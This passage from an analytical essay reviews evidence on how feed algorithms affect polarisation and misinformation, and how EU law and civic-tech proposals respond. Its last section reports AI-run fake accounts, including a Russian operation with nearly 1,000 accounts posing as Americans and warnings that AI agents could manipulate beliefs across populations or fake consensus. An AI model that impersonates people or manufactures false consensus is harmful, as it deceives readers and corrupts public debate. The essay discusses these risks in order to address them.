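*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the better evidence on affective polarisation, from an experiment that reordered posts within X's algorithmic feed. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or anti-democratic content, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four kinds counted as hostile.

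After three days with a normal feed, some participants spent a week with hostile posts pushed far down, while others had extra ones inserted. Participants then rated the opposing party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than a comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals about three years of the trend in American affective polarisation. Still, two degrees out of a hundred is small, and they didn't test whether the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness were clear while people were scrolling but had gone by the final survey.

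Piccardi and colleagues' experiment shows that ranking can increase or reduce people's dislike of each other. It doesn't show that X's own algorithm makes them more hostile than a chronological feed would, and Gauthier and colleagues found no sign of that a year earlier. The two experiments are compatible because cutting hostile posts by 91 per cent, as Piccardi and colleagues did, is a much more targeted change than replacing one whole feed with another.

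They also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, which counts against the essay's claim that the hunt for attention favours outrage. But political posts overall got more engagement than other posts, and a third of the political posts participants saw were hostile, so an algorithm that promotes politics because it is engaging will also promote a lot of hostility. Moving the hostile posts down had no measurable effect on how much people used X. Facebook users had likewise stayed as active as before when the company stopped rewarding angry reactions.

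All of these experiments miss one way that algorithms could cause harm. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. An experiment that gives two groups of readers different feeds can't detect this, because both groups read posts by people who have already adapted to the algorithm. If Clementson is right, the experiments underestimate the harm, but measuring it would require comparing whole platforms or countries.

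### Misinformation as cause or symptom

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev treat disinformation as a main product of the attention economy. Sceptics think this gets the order of events wrong. The researcher Sacha Altay has argued that people alarmed about misinformation exaggerate how much of it others see and how readily they believe it. Ceren Budak and colleagues similarly argued in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that exposure is low on average and concentrated among a fringe motivated to look for it. The philosopher Dan Williams describes misinformation as largely a symptom of distrust and political division. People who already distrust doctors or the government want claims that justify their distrust, and someone will supply them. On this view, removing the false claims would not remove the demand for them.

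The best evidence for the sceptics comes from another of the 2020 Meta experiments. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much content came from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Such content made up 1.1 per cent of what the median American user saw on Facebook and 0.1 per cent on Instagram. About 23 per cent of Facebook users received nearly 80 per cent of the Facebook total. The researchers then recruited nearly 16,000 volunteers and removed most of these posts from half of the volunteers' feeds for three months. This changed none of the ten outcomes measured, which included belief in false claims, polarisation and trust in the media. Nothing changed among the heaviest consumers either, though the estimates for them are less precise.

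Other studies suggest that people can come to hold false beliefs without much influence from social media. A working paper by Jason Reifler and his co-authors examines why so many Americans believe that fraud decided the 2020 election. It found that most Trump supporters came across little content about fraud of any kind. They stood out in reading fewer articles that rebutted the claims, partly because of the news outlets they preferred. *Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors*, a survey of 30,288 American adults, found that unfounded beliefs about the causes of autism were more common among people closer to the Republican Party, but less common among frequent users of social media.

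In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, gives several reasons for caution about the Meta result. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, so any source they missed counted as trustworthy. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day, and it ran during the same period of emergency measures. Averages also obscure the most exposed 2.5 per cent of users, nearly six million accounts, for whom untrustworthy sources supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so exposure may now be higher.

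*Fractured reality*, which Altay co-wrote, contains the fullest reply to the sceptics. It calls the choice between cause and symptom a false dichotomy. For instance, inequality can erode trust in institutions, which makes people more receptive to conspiracy theories, and these theories then deepen the division that made them attractive. In support, the Joint Research Centre cites studies that followed people over time and found that belief in misinformation predicted lower trust in traditional media, which in turn predicted more exposure to misinformation. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so could a third factor that drove both, such as anger at the government.

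The sceptics' low figures also depend on what researchers count. *Fractured reality* estimates that misinformation makes up 1 to 10 per cent of the news and civic content people consume online, and 10 to 30 per cent on contentious topics such as climate, health and the war in Ukraine. Altay's own research found that, in France, untrustworthy websites received 4 per cent of visits to news sites between 2017 and 2021, but 23 per cent of engagement with news on Facebook. In Germany, they received less than 1 per cent of visits to news sites.

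The higher range for contentious topics should be read with some care, because many of the studies behind it sampled available content rather than what people saw. In one, all of the top 50 TikTok videos about prostate cancer screening contained misinformation, but few people look for such videos. False beliefs are more common than false content is in either range. In one study covering several countries, 47 per cent of older adults were misinformed about important health issues. The Joint Research Centre admits that it's hard to attribute such beliefs to social media. If anything, the gap between how little false content people see and how many false beliefs they hold suggests that many of the beliefs come from elsewhere.

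One likely source is content that is accurate but misleading. In a study of Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines, posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false made up 0.3 per cent of views of vaccine content. Misleading posts that contained no false statement reached more than a fifth of American users, and the researchers estimated that these did 46 times as much as the flagged posts to put people off vaccination. This is the strongest point in the reply, because it means that misleading content can do harm even when outright falsehoods are rare. But it also shifts the problem from the disinformation that the essay emphasises to true stories with a misleading slant, which a platform can't remove just by checking facts.

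*Fractured reality* goes further and argues that much disinformation is no longer meant to be believed. Its example of the older kind, which was meant to be believed, is the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which many of its promoters later admitted was wrong. It contrasts that kind with the output of a "fantasy-industrial complex", a loose network of politicians, influencers, platforms and ordinary users who mix truth and falsehood into rival versions of reality. If so, the damage is to trust and common ground, and surveys that only measure belief in particular claims would miss it.

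That may describe some politicians well, but it is difficult to test, and the one relevant experiment doesn't favour it. Besides belief, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues measured trust in the media and polarisation, and neither changed. The theory could still be right, since the experiment lasted only three months and much of the rhetoric comes from politicians whose posts stayed in the feed. *Fractured reality* has conceded a good deal to the sceptics. It concludes that fighting misinformation alone largely treats symptoms, and it places more of the blame on economic insecurity, distrust and the business model of platforms.

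## The proposals for democratic control of platforms and what has become of them

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev argue for public power over platforms on the grounds that democratic societies would never have agreed to secret algorithms, hidden targeting and unannounced experiments on users if they had seen them coming. They say societies ended up with this internet only because companies built it one innovation and one algorithm change at a time.

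Nobody can test this directly, because voters never got to choose. But lawmakers did make some choices. In 1996 the US Congress deliberately shielded websites from most liability for what their users post, which helped the platforms grow. Surveys can at least show whether people accept the result now.

### Consent

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev write that the public "overwhelmingly rejects" manipulative targeting. Their evidence is a 2019 survey, which Lewandowsky co-wrote, of about 3,200 people in Germany, Great Britain and the United States. But the question was about personalised political advertising in general, which 61 per cent of both Germans and Britons and only 51 per cent of Americans called unacceptable. Sixty-two per cent of Americans were happy with personalised news feeds on social media, while most Germans and a bare majority of Britons were not.

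The more useful finding is that between 64 and 75 per cent of people in each country found personalised services more acceptable than the collection of the data those services need. This supports a weaker version of the consent claim, that societies would have negotiated better terms. Lewandowsky, Anastasia Kozyreva and Ralph Hertwig had already made a narrower argument in *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020), that using private information to target political messages stretches the idea of informed consent.

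Public opinion of social media has since worsened. Fagan's *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy* (2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. Most people thought social media led to manipulation and division, but most also said it informed people and gave them a voice in politics. According to AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans said it harmed democracy, and the share of people who called it bad for democracy had risen in 16 of the 26 countries with earlier data. People in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria were less likely to see harm than people in richer countries. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found a similar divide in the research.

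Such answers are good evidence about consent but poor evidence of what social media does, since people may be repeating what they have heard. They suggest that some societies might have accepted the internet in its present form and others refused it. The companies' power seems to be part of what bothers Americans. St. Aubin (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power*, reports that about seven in ten think social media companies have too much power, compared with 55 per cent for news outlets.

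### What Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev propose

Most of the proposals would give people information that platforms now withhold. Users would know which of their data an advertiser used to target them, and why an algorithm showed them one post and not another. During elections, everyone could see which messages each campaign was sending to whom, who was behind the campaign and how much it was spending. With that information, voters could have compared the FDP's two climate advertisements without help from activists. People would also control how others reuse their data, so that someone could share it with a national health service without a data broker obtaining it.

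Companies would have to tell the public what experiments they run on users and what those experiments do. They could keep their source code secret, but would have to explain the purpose and effects of each change to an algorithm. This rule is sensible because anyone could have understood a plain statement of how Facebook weighted emoji reactions and which posts gained from it, while few people could have learned much from the code. Regulators could spot-check how companies find and reduce the harm their designs cause.

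Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev call online anonymity a basic right, but they also want people to know whether a message comes from a real person, named or not, or from a campaign, company or state posing as one. Platforms would have to identify troll farms and networks of automated accounts. Pomerantsev had earlier taken a harder line. In Persuasion's *Democracy Dies in Disinformation*, he and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argued that such covert coordinated activity "should be illegal", based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the right to receive information as well as to impart it. Labelling fake accounts is milder than outlawing them, but it depends just as much on detecting them, because their operators won't label themselves.

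The last proposal is for rules that encourage civic tech, meaning technology built in the public interest to serve citizens and democratic processes. It builds on *How to Put Out Democracy's Dumpster Fire* (Applebaum and Pomerantsev, 2021), an article in The Atlantic about the loss of the local associations in which Americans once practised democracy. The article recommended opening algorithms to researchers and creating new public squares online, and it described what such a square might look like more concretely than "Technology and democracy" does.

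"Technology and democracy" gives the example of Polis, software that Taiwan's government has used for public consultations. People post short statements and vote on other people's, but they can't reply to them, which leaves little room for personal attacks. The software then highlights statements that otherwise opposed groups agree on. In a consultation about Uber, the company and its taxi rivals both took part. Uber agreed to train its drivers and pay transport taxes, and a large taxi firm promised better service. It's an attractive example, though a dispute between a few organised parties is easier to settle this way than one that divides a whole country.

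### What European law now requires

In December 2020, a year before the essay was published, the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms. The law therefore did not originate with the essay. It has applied in full since February 2024, and its strictest duties are for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Together with other EU laws, it covers much of what Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev wanted.

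| Proposal | Closest EU rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Know why an advertisement reached you | DSA Article 26: platforms show who paid and the main targeting criteria | Users don't see all the data behind the choice |
| Know why a post reached you | Articles 27 and 38: platforms explain their main ranking criteria, and the largest offer a feed without profiling | Explanations are general, not post by post |
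| See all election advertising | Article 39: the largest platforms keep a public archive. A 2024 regulation on political advertising adds details of sponsors and spending | Ordinary campaign posts fall outside the archive |
| Identify coordinated fake accounts | Articles 34 and 35: the largest platforms assess and reduce risks, including those from fake accounts | No general duty to label them |
| Control personal data | The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018 | Users must exercise most of these rights themselves |
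| Explain experiments and algorithm changes | Article 40: the largest platforms explain their algorithms and tests when regulators ask | The public doesn't get the same explanation |
| Let regulators spot-check | Articles 37, 69 and 72: yearly audits, inspections and access to algorithms | Regulators need staff who can use these powers |
| Encourage civic tech | None in the DSA | Funding depends on separate programmes |

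The Digital Services Act differs from the essay mainly in who gets information about platforms. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev want citizens to understand what platforms do, while the act gives the most revealing information to regulators and approved researchers. This is partly unavoidable, since few citizens would read an audit. But it means the act narrows the knowledge gap between platforms and ordinary users less than the gap between platforms and the state.

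Researchers now have a legal right to data that Facebook was free to withhold in 2021, when it closed the New York University accounts. But in *Fractured reality*, the Joint Research Centre reports that they still get significantly less access than the law provides. It hopes that more detailed rules from 2025 will help, though it doubts whether platforms will follow them in spirit. It also proposes a "CERN for Data and Democracy", a shared European centre large enough to study platforms on an industrial scale.

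The EU's rules on election advertising led Meta and Google to stop selling political advertising there altogether, a result that Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev didn't foresee. Since October 2025, political advertisements in the EU must carry a label that names the sponsor, and advertisers may use personal data to target them online only with a person's explicit consent. Both companies considered these requirements unworkable. A party in the EU can no longer use Facebook advertisements to promise different things to environmentalists and frequent flyers. But small parties have also lost a cheap way to reach voters, and campaigns now rely more on ordinary posts, which the feed algorithm ranks by criteria that the platform sets.

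Platforms have left a market in this way before. Zuckerman (2026), in *Civic Information Architecture*, recalls that Meta blocked news in Canada when the country passed a law in 2023 to make platforms share revenue with news publishers, and traffic to Canadian news sites fell steeply. A similar Australian law has worked better and brings publishers an estimated 200 million Australian dollars a year. A government that writes rules for a platform has to consider whether it could cope if the platform left.

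### The fine against X and the charge of censorship

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, ordering X to pay 120 million euros for three breaches. X sold blue "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who was behind an account, which misled users about whom they could trust. Its advertising archive was slow and left out essential details, such as who had paid. X also obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. The same day, TikTok settled a case about its own advertising archive by promising to fix it.

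All three breaches concern things that Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev wanted people to be able to find out, but the day before the decision, US Vice-President JD Vance accused the Commission of planning to punish X for refusing to censor. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, saying they had pressed American platforms to suppress speech. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA.

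The charge is wrong about the fine, because X could have complied with the whole decision without removing any posts. Most of the essay's proposals share this advantage. For example, a rule requiring advertisers to give their names leaves their advertisements in place.

The charge is stronger against the DSA's rules on risk. The largest platforms must assess and reduce "negative effects" on civic discourse and elections, a phrase that could cover much lawful speech. A cautious company might bury contentious posts to avoid trouble, even if no official asked it to. American experience suggests this worry is reasonable. As Zuckerman recounts, Facebook and Twitter blocked a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop weeks before the 2020 election, partly because they feared it was foreign disinformation, and reversed the decision under public pressure. Mark Zuckerberg later said that the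 Biden administration had been wrong to press Facebook over its content.

Defenders of the DSA can reply that platforms already bury and promote lawful speech for their own reasons. The DSA also requires platforms to tell users when they restrict a post and to let them appeal, which protects speakers from both companies and governments. This is a good reply as long as regulators are independent and assess only how a system works, but it would be weaker if they began to judge which opinions deserve an audience. The essay doesn't help much here because it never specifies how officials should decide that an algorithm has infringed someone's rights.

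### Changing the business model

Critics on the other side think transparency doesn't go far enough. Replying to the Atlantic article in *To Rein in Big Tech, Focus on Privacy, Antitrust and Real Harms to People*, Collins (2021) said that companies talk about their algorithms as if they "fell from the sky". She argued that it is important to study the algorithms but more important to hold companies liable for what their algorithms do, under existing laws against unfair and deceptive practices. She also wanted stronger competition law and limits on the data companies may collect.

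The essay's own arguments make this objection hard to answer. If platforms harm democracy because they sell attention, explaining how they capture it won't stop them from capturing it. In the study by Eslami and colleagues, people who learned about Facebook's algorithm went on to use Facebook more actively. Feldstein and Pomerantsev had reasonably called transparency a "necessary first step", but the essay doesn't describe what should follow it.

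The DSA may reach a little further than its critics expected. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the law because TikTok had not dealt properly with the risk of addiction. That would make a design meant to keep users on the platform longer unlawful in itself, though on grounds of health rather than democracy.

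*Fractured reality*, from the Joint Research Centre, targets the platforms' business model. It recommends a progressive tax on digital advertising, intended to make subscriptions and non-profit platforms more competitive. An advantage of the tax is that nobody has to decide which content is good. But it might do less than hoped, because platforms funded by subscriptions still need people to come back. Subscriptions also shut out people who don't pay, a problem Feldstein and Pomerantsev had raised earlier.

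The Joint Research Centre also suggests charging platforms according to how much harmful or misleading content auditors find in samples of their feeds. This would target the harm more precisely, but someone would have to decide which content is harmful or misleading, and the state would collect money based on that judgement. Accusations of censorship would be much better founded than they were over the fine against X.

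Its other main idea is to let users choose between algorithms made by different companies. For example, another firm could rank the posts in a person's Facebook feed, using that person's data while it stays with Facebook. Most of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited had stayed on the algorithmic feed although they were free to switch, so choice alone may change little for people who never touch their settings. More options could still help, because users who leave an engagement algorithm would have alternatives besides a chronological feed, such as an algorithm that moves hostile posts down, like the one Piccardi and colleagues tested. Australia's government has proposed a simpler rule that would let users opt out of recommended feeds, AsiaOne reports.

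The Joint Research Centre adopts a standard it calls "Minimum Viable Evidence", under which governments start testing remedies before researchers have firmly established the harm. This is defensible for trials that governments can reverse, but it is a weaker basis for a permanent tax because the experimental results are so mixed.

### A BBC for the internet

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev end with a comparison to early radio. In their account, John Reith fought for public interest broadcasting in 1920s Britain to balance the press barons and the dictatorships that radio was strengthening, which led to the BBC. They write that they do not know what the online equivalent would be.

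This history of the BBC is simplified. Radio manufacturers founded it in 1922 to give people a reason to buy radios, then hired Reith to run it. It became a public corporation in 1927. It also had no competitors in British broadcasting for decades, whereas a public social network would have to win people away from platforms their friends already use.

The essay takes the comparison from Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Case for Digital Public Infrastructure*, he argued that asking platforms to behave better isn't enough, and that societies should work out which technologies they need. He has also proposed paying for civic-minded platforms with a tax on commercial ones, according to Perry World House's *The Structural Disintegration of the Public Sphere*. His tax relies on the advertising business continuing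 to make money, whereas the Joint Research Centre's is meant to shrink that business.

By 2026 Zuckerman was less hopeful about public money. The Trump administration had withdrawn more than a billion dollars from American public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed it closed in January 2026. He concedes that public funding for local social networks would have been withdrawn too. The Joint Research Centre, writing for the EU, still wants governments to pay for European cloud services and social networks, and to require public bodies to use them. It argues that Europeans can't protect their democratic values on foreign-controlled platforms. But a later government in Europe could also withdraw its support for public infrastructure, as happened in the United States.

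Both put some hope in decentralised networks, where no single owner controls everything. On Mastodon, anyone can run a server with its own rules, and users of different servers can usually still read each other's posts. When the white nationalist network Gab adopted the software, many servers cut it off, and no central authority had to ban it. Bluesky is easier to use but decentralised mostly in theory, since one company runs nearly all the servers. A campaign to raise 30 million dollars for independent servers fell short. Zuckerman cites estimates that X gets about thirty times as many visits as Bluesky.

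Zuckerman's most persuasive example is the much smaller Front Porch Forum, an email-based network for Vermont towns where neighbours mostly advertise second-hand sales and look for lost pets. In 2024 the state's public broadcaster used it to collect several hundred comments from each county and planned its election coverage around the issues people raised. Zuckerman argues that few people want a social network devoted to politics, but they can use a network they already belong to for politics when they need to. Front Porch Forum is probably a better guide to civic tech than the BBC.

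### Accounts run by AI

In 2021, running a convincing fake account usually required a person at the keyboard. Language models have since taken over much of that work. The Observer's *AI swarms are mass producing credible misinformation* (2026) describes a Russian operation with nearly 1,000 accounts that posed as Americans on X. It also discusses a paper in the journal *Science* warning that language models combined with autonomous agents could manipulate beliefs across whole populations.

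Generative AI's influence on elections is still mostly a forecast. The Joint Research Centre finds only limited evidence that the technology has changed the course of recent elections. It still takes the risk seriously, partly because of an evaluation of 466,000 AI-generated claims in which greater persuasiveness went with lower accuracy.

Language models make the right to know whether a person is speaking harder to enforce. Investigators have often caught fake networks because the accounts repeated each other, but a language model can give each account its own style and history. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, but someone running a covert campaign will ignore that. Platforms could instead ask users to prove that they are human, though careless checks would destroy the anonymity that Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev also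 call a right. Platforms may be able to confirm that an account belongs to a unique person without revealing which one, but people could still sell or lend their credentials.

The right itself also needs restating. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev distinguish real people from organisations that pretend to be people. A citizen who openly uses an AI system to polish a post fits the first group well enough, but one who sets up five hundred agents to argue for a sincerely held opinion fits neither. Those agents would mislead readers into thinking that five hundred people agree. A label showing how many accounts one person or organisation controls would address this better than one that only separates humans from machines.

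The same problem affects the civic tech that is supposed to replace the attention economy. Polis finds consensus by counting votes, so anyone who can create fake voters can produce a false consensus. Zuckerman describes New Jersey using a similar online tool to rank residents' hopes and fears about AI in the workplace, and he sees promise in using AI to help governments understand large numbers of public comments. Those uses depend on knowing that the comments come from residents, which a town network can check more easily than a global platform.
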